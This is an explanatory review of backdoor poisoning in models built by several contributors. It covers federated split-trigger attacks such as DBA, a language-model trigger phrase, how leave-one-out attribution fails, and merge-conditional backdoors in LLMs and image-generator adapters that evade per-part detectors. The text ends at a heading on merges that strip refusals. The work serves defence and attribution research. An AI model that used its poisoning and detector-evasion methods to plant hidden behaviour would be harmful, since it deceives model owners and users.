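# Backdoors split across several contributors and the limits of blaming one source

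## What is a backdoor, and what would it mean to trace one to a contributor?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so its owner can test it at length and see nothing wrong. Attackers usually plant backdoors by tampering with the material a model learns from, much of which now comes from outside the organisation that builds the model. Hospitals pool patient records, phones send small updates to a shared keyboard model, and developers publish model parts that strangers download and combine. Each party that supplies data, updates or parts to a jointly built model is a contributor, or source.

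If the finished model has a backdoor, its owner will want to know which contributor put it there. This is simple to answer when one party supplied all the bad material. It is harder when the backdoor results from several contributions combined, and harder still when some of them look harmless on their own.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

A model of this kind is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. The training data is a collection of examples, each pairing an input with the output the builder wants. A training program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs match the examples. The model learns whatever regularities in the examples predict the label, without anyone writing a rule for what a stop sign looks like. Anyone who can slip examples into the training data can therefore add a regularity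 of their own. This is poisoning, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines broadly as an adversarial attack during the training stage.

The standard image example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used a detector that sorts US traffic signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The researchers copied training pictures of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, and changed the label to "speed limit". After training, the detector classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary pictures it averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a detector trained only on clean data, a gap an owner would hardly notice. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

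In this example, the yellow square is the trigger and the altered pictures are poisoned samples. The 90.3% is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The attacker here controlled the whole training process, which someone who only supplies data would not, but the backdoor comes mainly from the altered examples.

Language models can carry backdoors too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Some poisoned samples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and show the model agreeing with the user. The trained model then agrees with the user's wrong answer whenever the phrase appears, with an attack success rate near 1.00, and otherwise answers as well as before. To find the phrase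 by testing, the model's owner would have to guess a sequence of several word pieces from a vocabulary of about fifty thousand.

There are few documented attacks outside the laboratory, and NIST lists three. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal until it misclassified the family. None of these attacks clearly planted a trigger, but all three systems kept learning from material that outsiders sent in, as a jointly built model does.

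### Three ways of building a model together

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, imagine four hospitals that want to train one diagnostic model on all their patients' records. The simplest way is for every hospital to send its records to one place, where one program trains the model. If privacy law prevents this, the hospitals can pool the data inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that hides its contents from outsiders. The hospitals send in encrypted records, and only the trained model comes out. The hardware can also issue a signed statement of who contributed data and how the training ran. The hospitals may therefore have an excellent record of who took part but no way to read what anyone supplied.

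Federated training leaves the data where it is. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, set out the steps of one round. A central server sends the current shared model to a random selection of participants, known as clients. Each client trains that model further on its own data and returns the result. The difference between the model a client received and the model it sends back is its update. With K clients and updates Δ₁ to Δ_K, the server computes the average

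(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K) / K

and moves the shared model in that direction. Then the next round begins. Equal weights keep a malicious client from gaining influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset. A malicious client can still poison its own data and train honestly on it, or tamper with the update directly, and the server sees only updates in either case. Some systems hide even those. As Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out, secure aggregation masks each user's update cryptographically before it reaches the server, which makes it impossible to screen the updates one by one.

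The third arrangement is merging, which combines the weights of several trained models into one without further training. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), merging works best when all the models descend from the same starting model, because their weights then stay close enough together that averaging them still gives a usable model. Simple averages of models trained separately from scratch usually perform very badly.

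Often the parts are not whole models but adapters. An adapter is a small add-on set of weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay as they were. In the common type called LoRA, the adapter for each large matrix of weights consists of two thin matrices, whose product has the same shape as the large one and is simply an addition to it. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a LoRA adapter of width 16 has about 131,000 numbers where the original has nearly 17 million. *Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space* (2025) gives the basic recipe for merging. If W₀ is the original matrix and ΔW₁ to ΔW_T are the changes that T adapters make to it, the merged matrix is

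W₀ + α(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔW_T)

where α sets how strongly the additions count. Whoever does the merging needs only the adapters, and may know nothing about the data behind them.

### Leaving one contributor out

Suppose the hospitals discover a backdoor in their model. An obvious way to find the culprit is the leave-one-source-out test, in which they rebuild the model without hospital A, check whether the backdoor disappears, and then do the same for B, C and D.

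A little notation makes the test precise. Let S be any set of contributors, and let v(S) be the strength of the backdoor, usually its ASR, in a model built only from the contributions of S. The notation comes from cooperative game theory, where v(S) is what a coalition S can achieve by itself. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, use it to measure how much single data points help a model's accuracy, and *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) does the same for whole sources. If N is the set of all contributors, the score of contributor i is

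v(N) − v(N without i).

If the hospitals' model has an ASR of 0.95 and the model without C's records has an ASR of 0.02, then C's score is 0.93 and C becomes the suspect. Real scores are rarely this clear, because a trigger can cause errors even in a clean model. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of a detector trained without poisoned samples fell from 90.0% to 82.0% when the signs carried the yellow square. A backdoor therefore "disappears" when v falls to about the level of a clean model, which may be above zero.

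The score also depends on the investigator's choices. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) name three in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*: which behaviour to measure, how to change the data, and how to obtain the altered model. In experiments on pictures of clothing, they ranked training examples by the effect of removing them and by the effect of giving them extra weight. The two rankings differed, even though the researchers computed both effects exactly. Training also involves chance, so the score should be averaged over repeated runs.

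The more practical obstacle is cost. The test takes little computation for merged adapters, because the investigator only has to redo a sum with one term missing. But large language models are often far too expensive to retrain even once for this. The data may also be gone, since privacy rules can oblige data owners to delete their records after training, as Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) note in *UTrace*.

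The test could mislead us even if we were able to rebuild the model as often as we liked and measure every result exactly. Two contributors, A and B, are enough to show how. In each case below, the finished model has a full-strength backdoor, and a model built with neither contribution has none.

| Case | v(A alone) | v(B alone) | v(A and B) | Remove A | Remove B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | backdoor ends | backdoor ends |
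| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | no change | no change |

When the backdoor needs both A's and B's contributions, each gets a score of 1. An attacker might aim for this by dividing the trigger into pieces and giving each contributor one piece to train on (a split-trigger attack), though whether the model then requires every piece would have to be tested. When either contribution is enough, both scores are 0. An investigator who treats a positive score as proof of guilt would accuse both contributors in the first case and neither in the second, even though A and B play symmetrical parts in both cases and the backdoor came from what they supplied.

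A and B can easily bring about the "either suffices" case by supplying the same poisoned samples. Rose and colleagues prove an idealised version of this claim. If some model fits both a clean dataset and a poisoned one as well as any model can fit either, then the models that best fit a mixture of the two are the same whatever the proportions, as long as each dataset has some share. The condition is plausible for a backdoor because ordinary pictures of stop signs have no yellow square on them, so fitting them doesn't conflict with fitting the poisoned ones. Removing one of two poisoned contributors lowers the share of poison but not to zero, so retraining leads back to the same set of models.

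Real training does not reach the best possible fit, and the amount of poison matters in practice. Gu and colleagues found that an attack on a digit recogniser failed more often on triggered images when poisoned samples made up a smaller fraction of the data. Removing one of two duplicate sources might therefore weaken a backdoor a little. But the leave-one-out test has the same weakness with innocent data. In a small example by Zhang and colleagues, three training points had non-zero leave-one-out values, but every value became zero once the researchers duplicated the dataset.

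Removing A and B together would expose the duplicates, but nobody knows in advance which groups to remove. Two contributors form four possible sets, counting the empty one, ten form 1,024, and twenty form more than a million. Even knowing v for every set would not settle which contributor, if any, is a cause, because that depends on which formal test of causation one accepts.

### Cause, supplier and blame

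"Who is responsible for the backdoor?" runs together three questions, and they call for different evidence.

Tracing a backdoor can mean finding which samples, updates or weights produced the behaviour. Much of the work on tracing in pooled training addresses this question. Its methods, called poison forensics, start from an input that the deployed model got wrong and work back to the training examples that led to the error. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) observes that these methods assume a server that holds all the training data. In federated training, the server doesn't have the examples, so it has to search for the responsible clients instead.

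Identifying who supplied the material is a separate matter that depends on records such as logs, signatures and signed statements from protected hardware. These records identify accounts, and one attacker may control several. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks on recommendation systems in which one attacker submits ratings through many fake users. In their federated experiments, Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker controls a tenth of all clients and that these clients can share triggers and updates. Rose and colleagues expect attackers to spread poison over several datasets so that each looks less suspicious.

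The result of the leave-one-source-out test depends on how accounts are grouped into contributors. Suppose accounts A and B hold the same poison and belong to one person. Removing either account alone leaves the backdoor in place, so the test finds nothing. If the investigator knows who owns the accounts and removes both together, the backdoor goes away and the test gives the right answer. The values of v are the same in both cases, but the model's builder often has no way to know which grouping is correct.

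Attribution concerns what a contribution did to the model, while blame also depends on what its supplier knew, intended or neglected. A hospital may pass on records in good faith after an intruder has altered them. Another contributor may gather pictures from the web, where, as Goldblum and colleagues note, attackers can leave corrupted data for collection programs to pick up. Both would have supplied poisoned data that someone else planted, though either may have been careless. Rose and colleagues write of "compromised" data owners for much the same reason, and they design their tracing tool to keep false accusations rare because an accusation can have legal consequences for an innocent party.

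A contributor can also be at fault without having a causal effect. If A poisoned its records on purpose and B unknowingly passed on copies of the same samples, A and B both score zero. The scores would be the same if B were the attacker and A the victim.

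## What happens when a trigger is split among participants in federated training?

Researchers tend to describe the split-trigger attack as producing the "both needed" case, in which the backdoor exists only in the combination of contributions. Dao and colleagues write that the backdoor activates only when all the necessary fragments are present, "making it harder to attribute the attack to any single client". But until late 2026 there was very little evidence on whether backdoors in trained models really need all the fragments to activate, and most of the later evidence suggests they don't.

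### Four clients with one bar each

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the distributed backdoor attack, the best-known attack of this kind. Earlier attacks on federated training gave every malicious client the same whole trigger. In DBA, the trigger for a model that reads handwritten digits is four white bars near the top left corner, in two rows of two, each bar one pixel high and four pixels wide. Four malicious clients take one bar each. Each client draws its bar on some of its own pictures, changes their labels to "2", and mixes them with correctly labelled ones, so that 20 of the 64 examples in a training batch are poisoned. It then trains on the mixture and sends its update to the server as usual. No client trains on a picture with all four bars, but the researchers test the finished model with all four.

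A trigger can be split across the fields of a record as well as the parts of an image. In a version of the attack on loan records, where each client represented one US state, three malicious clients each set two fields of the record to values slightly above the highest in the data and changed the loan's recorded status.

Xie and colleagues tried two schedules. In one, all the malicious clients took part in every round. In the other, each sent a single update, multiplied by a large factor (100 for the image tasks) so that it would survive averaging with the honest updates. On the digit task, the four malicious clients sent these updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. For comparison, a single attacker who trained on the whole trigger sent one scaled-up update in round 18. After 50 rounds, the split attack still had an ASR of 89%, while the single attacker's ASR had fallen to 21%.

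The researchers also used heat maps to show which parts of a picture drove the model's answer. The model still classified a handwritten 4 as a 4 when any one of the bars was added, and the heat maps showed that it wasn't relying on the corner. With all four bars, it classified the digit as a 2. These pictures probably contributed a lot to the attack's reputation.

Each malicious client's data is still harmful on its own. A picture of a 7 with a white bar in the corner and the label "2" is mislabelled whatever the other three clients supply, and nearly a third of the examples in a malicious client's digit batches are like that. An inspector who could read the data could object to it without knowing the full trigger. The attackers escape such inspection because nobody else sees their data. Their updates also look somewhat more ordinary than a lone attacker's. Xie and colleagues measured how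 far each update lay from a robust average of all the updates. On the digit task, the average distances were between 1.0 and 1.5 for the four clients that split the trigger and 2.6 for the attacker with the whole trigger.

### Larger and overlapping splits

Later attacks also split the trigger but distribute the pieces differently. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called FCBA, which gives each malicious client a different combination of pieces. A trigger with four pieces has 2⁴ = 16 subsets. Excluding the empty set and the full trigger leaves 14, one for each of 14 malicious clients. Four clients therefore train on a single piece, six on two pieces and four on three.

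Liu and colleagues wanted a backdoor that lasts after the attackers stop. After 120 rounds of honest training, FCBA still had an ASR of 99.5% on handwritten digits, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 57.8% on German traffic signs. DBA had 64.6%, 70.7% and 1.0%. The researchers had both attacks alter the same total number of pixels. On the digit task, for example, each FCBA batch had 3 poisoned samples with 2 pieces on average, over 14 clients, and each DBA batch had 21 samples with 1 piece, over 4 clients, so both totals were 84 pieces. But the attacks still differed in how many clients sent poisoned updates. Liu and colleagues saw part of this problem and also ran DBA over 14 rounds, once with four clients and once with 14. They concluded that spreading the poison over more rounds was enough to make a backdoor last longer, that the combined triggers also helped,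 and that the effect of using more clients was uncertain.

Another successor, SSRDBA, borrows from secret sharing, a cryptographic method of dividing a secret so that any large enough group can recover it. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of such attacks that also reports new experiments, describes the method. The attacker arranges n pieces of the trigger in a circle and gives each of n clients m neighbouring pieces. Each piece goes to m clients and is lost only if all of them drop out, so any n − m + 1 clients cover the whole trigger. With four pieces and two per client, any three clients are enough. This protects the attacker against clients that the server never samples or that refuse to cooperate. It also makes the job harder for an investigator who removes one client at a time, because every piece is still in the training data after each removal.

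### More attackers or a split trigger?

In Xie and colleagues' comparison, the split attack (DBA) differs from the single-attacker version in two ways. It divides the trigger, and it has four clients sending poisoned updates rather than one. The researchers matched the number of altered pixels to within a few per cent but did not match the number of attackers. In an appendix, they also let the single attacker send four updates, each with about a quarter of the poison. When they did this by lowering the share of poisoned samples in each batch, DBA did better on loans and digits, and the single attacker did better on both sets of photographs. They did not consider this test fully fair either, because the single attacker attacked four times and each DBA client only once.

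Xie and colleagues also use the number of attackers to explain one of their results. FoolsGold is a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other. Under it, the split attack on digits reached an ASR of 91.6% by round 30, while the single attacker reached 2.9%. Each of the four split clients kept a weight of about 1, as the lone attacker did, so together they had almost four times the lone attacker's influence. Xie and colleagues attribute the split attack's success to this combined weight. Splitting the trigger may also have helped, because four clients with identical triggers might have looked more alike and lost weight. The experiment had no such group, so we can't tell.

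Dao and colleagues compared equal numbers of malicious clients and found that the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which splits the trigger among attackers, did worse than a fixed trigger they all shared. When the server picked clients at random, DBA's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 averaged 37.8% near the end of the attack, against 58.2% for the fixed trigger. On a handwriting task, the figures were 0.2% and 65.2%. DBA was also weaker on CIFAR-10 under FoolsGold (22.6% against 86.5%) and under the other defence that Xie and colleagues had reported it could evade (61.6% against 81.0%). Dao and colleagues attribute DBA's weakness to random sampling, since attackers holding different pieces of the trigger rarely take part in the same round. They report that DBA grew stronger when they forced the attackers to participate together. However, their comparison is also confounded, because a DBA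 sample carried only a fraction of the trigger pixels that a fixed-trigger sample did.

Lian and colleagues set out to separate the two factors. They first reviewed 19 studies of backdoors planted by several clients and found none that compared a split trigger with a whole trigger used by the same attackers. They also checked 15 papers from leading conferences that used DBA to test some other attack or defence, and none of them tested the pieces one by one.

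They then simulated 875 training runs. In the main setting, the server sampled ten of 100 clients per round. The attack lasted 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds of honest training. Runs in each matched set had the same clients, data and sampling sequence, and differed only in what the malicious clients did. The table gives the full trigger's average ASR on CIFAR-10 for the four main arrangements, using ResNet-18, a standard image network.

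| Arrangement | Malicious clients | Each one trains on | ASR when the attack ends | ASR 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | the whole trigger | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| B | 4 | the whole trigger | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| C | 4 | one piece, as in DBA | 86.4% | 43.6% |
| D | 4 | two neighbouring pieces, as in SSRDBA | 88.4% | 56.6% |

Comparing A with B gives the effect of adding attackers, and comparing B with C gives the effect of splitting the trigger. The second comparison works because the four clients in B and C send the same number of updates, trained on the same number of poisoned samples and given the same weight in the average. In this example, going from one attacker to four raises the ASR by about 36 points at both times. Splitting the trigger barely changes the ASR at first but lowers it by about 10 points later. The overlapping shares in D avoid that drop with half the trigger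 pixels of B.

Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every run of every configuration where Lian and colleagues measured the effect, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the configuration. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both arrangements had an equal chance to be tuned.

That last condition excludes some large losses. On two small convolutional networks, one for digits and one for pictures of clothing, the split trigger trailed the whole one by up to 56 points. Lian and colleagues traced the gap to the number of passes that malicious clients made over their data. They had set it to two, the smallest number that worked for arrangement B, and at that setting the split backdoor often failed to take hold at all. When each arrangement could use its best setting, which was six passes for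 both, the split trigger beat the whole one by 0.8 to 8.7 points on average. I therefore don't think splitting itself explains the 56-point gap, though the gap does show that a split trigger can need more training.

No comparison can match split and whole triggers on both the number of samples and the total number of trigger pixels, because a sample with one piece has only a quarter of the trigger pixels of a sample with all four. Lian and colleagues therefore added an arrangement in which four clients put the whole trigger on a quarter as many samples. Compared with this arrangement, the split trigger on CIFAR-10 was 5.8 points ahead when the attack ended and 1.5 points behind 100 rounds later.

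They also repeated DBA's schedule of single, scaled-up updates on CIFAR-10, with somewhat different training settings. After 100 rounds of honest training, the split attack was 8.5 points ahead of one attacker who had sent one update, much as Xie and colleagues had reported. But four attackers with the whole trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that single attacker. One attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of those four and also beat the split attack, so DBA's lead in this setting came from sending four updates.

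Splitting the trigger helped a little more in a test modelled on FCBA. Fourteen attackers with different subsets of the pieces beat fourteen with the whole trigger in every run, by 9.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 points on clothing after 100 rounds. Increasing the number of attackers from one to fourteen added far more, 58.2 and 83.4 points respectively.

For anyone tracing a backdoor, it matters whether its strength comes from splitting the trigger or from the number of attackers. If it came from the split, each client would hold a part that is of little use without the others. If it comes from the number of attackers, the clients all supply much the same thing, and one contribution can partly replace another.

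### Does the model need all the pieces?

To answer this, Lian and colleagues tested finished models with every non-empty set of trigger pieces, which gives 15 sets for four pieces. ASR(T) is the attack success rate when the test pictures carry only the pieces in set T. Unlike v(S), it can be measured on a single finished model without retraining.

The researchers counted a trigger as working if its ASR was at least 0.8 and as failing if it was at most 0.2. This gives three kinds of backdoor:

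- **Necessary composition:** the full trigger reaches 0.8 and every smaller set of pieces stays at or below 0.2.
- **Independently effective pieces:** at least one piece reaches 0.8 by itself.
- **Partial composition:** the full trigger reaches 0.8, but the model fits neither description above.

If the full trigger falls short of 0.8, the backdoor counts as not implanted. The main experiment produced 60 undefended models for each arrangement. The table's last column compares the best single piece with the full trigger, using the median over models in which the full trigger worked at least half the time.

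| Each client trained on | Necessary | Partial | Independent | Not implanted | Best piece ÷ full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one piece | 0 | 24 | 19 | 17 | 0.86 |
| two pieces | 0 | 51 | 5 | 4 | 0.62 |
| the whole trigger | 0 | 57 | 0 | 3 | 0.19 |

No model needed all the pieces of the trigger. In models whose attackers had split the trigger among themselves, the best single piece reached a median of 86% of the full trigger's attack success rate, and adding the other three pieces gained a median of only 13 points. The models that came closest to needing the whole trigger were those whose attackers had all trained on the whole trigger. In those models, the best piece reached 19%, and the other three added 76 points.

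This is the opposite of the attack's reputation, but it makes sense given the clients' training data. A DBA client's poisoned samples pair a single bar with the label "2", which trains the model to output "2" when that bar is present. No client supplies pictures with one bar and the correct label, which would discourage this. A client with the whole trigger supplies only pictures with all four bars, so the model isn't directly trained on how to label a picture with just one.

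"Partial composition" includes both a model in which one piece reaches 0.79 and a model in which single pieces do almost nothing but three together work fairly well. The 24 partial cases among the split-trained models are therefore weak evidence that the pieces depend on each other. Most of the 17 failures come from small convolutional networks with only two training passes, where the backdoor tended to take hold almost fully in some runs and hardly at all in others. This variation between runs complicates any comparison between sources.

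The 2020 heat maps conflict with these results less than they may seem to. They show individual digits, and Xie and colleagues took their further examples from round 16 of an attack that began around round 10. They also observed that the full trigger gained strength faster than the single bars, so an early snapshot could show bars failing alone even if some would work later. These results also have some support from outside image classification. According to Lian and colleagues, an earlier study of attacks on models that classify graphs (networks of linked points) found that local pieces could be as effective as the full trigger.

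### Where the pieces sit

DBA places its four bars within a few pixels of each other, but the split attack works better when they are farther apart. Lian and colleagues moved the bars apart on CIFAR-10 and compared split and whole triggers 100 rounds after the attack. The split trigger was 9.6 points behind with the compact layout, 3.8 points ahead with the bars eight pixels apart, and 16.6 points ahead with one bar in each corner of the picture. Moving the bars to the corners raised the result by 28.5 points for the split trigger but only 2.3 points for the whole trigger.

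With the corner layout, the split trigger also did better with a second network, on greyscale versions of the same photographs and on German traffic signs, where its lead was only 2.6 points. But on the two small convolutional networks, it was about 63 points behind when the attack ended. Lian and colleagues did not repeat that test with more training passes.

Xie and colleagues had found the opposite. Bars in the four corners gave low success rates on all three sets of pictures, and they suggested that the network could not connect pieces so far apart because its early layers process only small neighbourhoods. The two studies used different schedules, with single, scaled-up updates in the 2020 test and many ordinary updates from randomly sampled clients in the 2026 test. Nobody has yet tested the corner layout under both schedules in one experiment, so the reason for the disagreement is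 unknown. It is also unclear whether the gain comes from the distance between the bars or their position near the edges.

If single pieces work as triggers on their own, the network would not have to connect them, which would fit the later result. Single pieces do work in the corner layout. Lian and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor by further training on 100 clean pictures. Afterward, the full trigger still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.7%, and the best single corner piece had an ASR of 66.6%.

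Neural Cleanse, a stronger repair, had more effect. It searches for a small pattern that sends pictures of every class to one label, then retrains the model to ignore that pattern. In the corner layout, it cut the whole-trigger backdoor's success rate to 35.4% but left the split one at 58.4%. None of the 30 repaired models ended up with the full trigger disabled but a single piece still working.

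Splitting gave no comparable advantage against filters that screen updates before the server averages them. With the compact layout on CIFAR-10, three such filters left the whole-trigger backdoor at 9% to 28% and the split one at 3% to 9%. They also let split updates through no more often than whole-trigger updates.

### Testing one piece at a time

If one piece of a split trigger works on its own, an auditor can test it without the other pieces. Suppose the four hospitals had pooled their scans, and an auditor noticed a small white bar on some of hospital A's scans, always with the same diagnosis. The auditor could add that bar to clean scans and run them through the finished model. If the diagnosis changes most of the time, the auditor has shown that hospital A's records contain a working trigger, even without knowing that B, C and D hold other bars. In this respect, DBA is a weaker case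 against blaming individual sources than its reputation suggests.

The auditor first needs to find the bar, which is possible only where someone is allowed to read the data. In federated training, finding the malicious clients is a separate problem for tracing tools. Testing every suspect this way may also fail, because the 86% figure is for the best of the four pieces, and a client with a weak piece might pass.

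A successful test also doesn't show that hospital A could have planted the backdoor alone. All four clients trained towards the same label with similar-looking bars, so one client's samples may have strengthened the model's response to another's piece of the trigger. Settling this would require training a model with A as the only malicious contributor, which gives v(A alone). Lian and colleagues never trained a model with just one of the split clients, or with one of them missing.

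Their results suggest that the backdoor would probably survive the leave-one-source-out test. If we remove A, the other three clients still train on their own bars, and a test picture with the full trigger still contains those three bars. Since the best single bar has most of the effect of all four, the remaining three would probably be enough. The same applies to removing B, C or D, so every client would get a low score. DBA would then look more like the "either suffices" case, even though testing single pieces could expose at least some of the attackers.

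It is uncertain how far these findings extend beyond the experiments, which tested image classifiers using four-piece triggers, small patches on small images, and servers that simply average the updates. Each comparison rests on five runs, and chance alone would make all five point the same way one time in sixteen. Lian and colleagues also designed several of the tests, including the corner layouts, after seeing the main results. The effect of adding attackers is large and consistent enough to be credible despite these limitations, but the effect of layout needs an independent check.

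The finding that the backdoor did not need every piece of the trigger also comes from attacks that train each client only on its own pieces. An attacker who wanted a backdoor that needs every piece could add correctly labeled pictures that carry only some of the pieces, so that the model learns to ignore incomplete triggers. None of the arrangements in the study included such pictures. Attackers who supply model parts for merging can pursue the same aim more directly by designing parts that need each other.

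## Can model parts that pass every test alone form a backdoor when combined?

They can if one party designs the parts together. Since 2025, researchers have built such parts for image classifiers, language models and image generators. In the clearest cases, each part behaves normally alone, and the combination does what the attacker wants almost every time. Lian and colleagues did not find this dependence on the combination, called necessary composition, in any of their split-trigger models.

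*Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) reported that merging a backdoored language model with other models of the same kind greatly weakened the backdoor, even when the other models were not entirely secure. Other researchers then made backdoors that survive merging, first for image classifiers in *BadMerging* (2024) and later for large language models in *RogueMerge* (2026). Both attacks need only one malicious contributor. In *BadMerging*, the attacker can plant the backdoor in a task supplied by another contributor's innocent model, so an investigator who blamed that contributor would accuse the wrong party. In attacks like these, one of the models is already compromised before the merge, so the obvious precaution is to check each model first.

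### Training for two goals at once

*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this precaution can fail. The paper compares older attacks to sewage in beer, where one bad ingredient spoils the mixture, and its own attack to Mentos in Coke, where two harmless ingredients react.

MergeBackdoor trains all the models that will later be merged (the upstream models) side by side and maintains a trial merge of them. On inputs with the trigger, training rewards each upstream model for the correct answer and the trial merge for the attacker's answer. At each step, the method combines the corrections from both goals, applies them to the upstream models and recomputes the trial merge. Training on ordinary inputs with correct labels keeps all the models useful.

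The two goals can coexist because they apply to different sets of weights. If two upstream models have weights θ₁ and θ₂, a simple merge has the weights

(θ₁ + θ₂) / 2

which is a third model, different from both. A network's behaviour at the midpoint is not the average of its behaviour at the two ends, so a training program can demand one answer at θ₁ and θ₂ and another answer halfway between them.

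Wang and colleagues tested this on an image classifier (ViT), a text classifier (BERT) and two large language models, Llama 2 and Mistral. They used six image datasets and six text datasets, and usually merged models trained for different tasks. One pair combined a classifier for small colour photographs with one for handwritten digits. Every upstream model's attack success rate was at the level of random guessing before merging, but the rate rose to nearly 1.0 afterwards. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was comparable to that of normally trained models before and after merging.

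A classifier that ignores the trigger will still put some triggered inputs in the attacker's class, perhaps a tenth of them if there are ten equally common classes and half if there are two. An upstream model that does no better than random guessing therefore shows no sign of responding to the trigger, even if its attack success rate on a two-class task is far above the 0.2 that Lian and colleagues allowed for a failed trigger.

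The backdoor appeared under four common merging methods, and it persisted when the researchers added clean models to the merge. Existing detectors, even those with the most information, found nothing wrong with the upstream models. Detectors that search for a trigger can be expected to fail here, because no trigger has an effect before the models are merged. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the merged model. The attack also takes little compute, as training a pair of image or text classifiers took about five hours on a machine with two graphics processors.

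Unlike the split-trigger attack, MergeBackdoor explicitly penalises each part for showing the behaviour alone. This requires much more of the attacker, who needs access to all the upstream models while they are training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* that such full control may be unrealistic. The requirement is less of an obstacle if the attacker publishes all the parts and waits for someone to combine them.

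### How two effects can cancel in each part

MergeBackdoor uses training to find weights that meet both goals. *LoRango* (2026) describes an attack with a more visible mechanism, aimed at models that generate images from text. Users of these models often load several adapters at once, such as one for a character and one for a painting style. The attack consists of two adapters, called the Signature and the Payload. Each does a useful, ordinary job, but when a user loads both, the model changes the picture in a way the user did not ask for, such as by replacing the subject or the style.

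Loading the partner adapter triggers the attack, so the prompt needs no special words. With a matched pair, the attack success rate was 98.7% on the image generator SDXL and 97.9% on an older one, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Another AI model judged 3,000 images for each figure. With only one adapter of the pair loaded, the rate was between 2.8% and 4.6%, and with ordinary adapters it was 0%.

The Signature adds a faint pattern to the numbers in some of the model's inner layers. The Payload contains a detector for that pattern and two branches with opposite effects on the picture, which normally cancel out. When the detector finds the pattern, one branch grows stronger, and the difference between the two changes the picture.

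As an example with invented numbers, suppose the first branch contributes 5 × g, where g is the setting of a gate inside the model, and the second contributes −5. The gate is normally set to 1, and the matching Signature raises it to 3.

| Adapters loaded | First branch | Second branch | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature only | none | none | 0 |
| Payload only | 5 × 1 = 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Payload and its own Signature | 5 × 3 = 15 | −5 | 10 |
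| Payload and another pair's Signature | 5 × 1.04 = 5.2 | −5 | 0.2 |

The net push is the Payload's 5 multiplied by the change in the gate, so it is zero when either factor is zero. The Signature alone has no branches to produce a push, and the Payload alone has the branches but cannot unbalance them.

This can happen even though loading two adapters only adds their weights to the original ones, because the effects of those weights do not simply add up. The model feeds the output of one layer into the next, and within a layer it multiplies some numbers by others. The Signature changes one factor in such a product, and the Payload changes the other.

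*LoRango* measures the interaction between the two adapters, which is the part of their joint effect that the sum of their separate effects leaves out. It takes the result with both adapters, subtracts the result with each one alone, and adds back the result with neither. In the invented example, the interaction is 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 10, the entire push. For the success rates on SDXL, it is 98.7 − 2.8 − 3.4 + 0 = 92.5 percentage points, so nearly all of the attack's success depends on combining the adapters.

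In the real adapters, the cancellation is approximate and takes place in several layers. The researchers tested its role by removing parts of it, using 100 images per condition. The cancellation that protects the final picture mainly hides the attack. Without it, the pair still succeeded 97% of the time, but the average squared pixel error in pictures made with either adapter alone rose from 0.005 to 0.071. The cancellation in the inner layers helps the attack work. Without it, the success rate fell from 99% to 66%, while the pixel error stayed the same.

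The adapters also set off the behaviour almost only when combined with their own partners. In a set of four pairs, mismatched combinations set it off in 0.5% of 1,200 cases. In a set of eight pairs, none of 5,600 mismatched cases did. Adding up to four unrelated adapters to a matched pair left its success rate at 87% or higher.

These adapters may not pass every possible test. A rate of 2.8% over 3,000 images is 84 images, and the ordinary adapters produced none. An inspector who knew which change to look for could probably tell the difference with enough images. But someone inspecting a style adapter has no reason to count how often it turns the subject into one particular other thing.

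*LoRango* also differs from MergeBackdoor in how it prevents each part from showing the backdoor behaviour alone. Its design goals include a penalty for either adapter doing so, but the researchers did not use every such penalty in every run. The opposing branches provide some of the suppression that MergeBackdoor gets from training.

### Merges that remove a model's refusals

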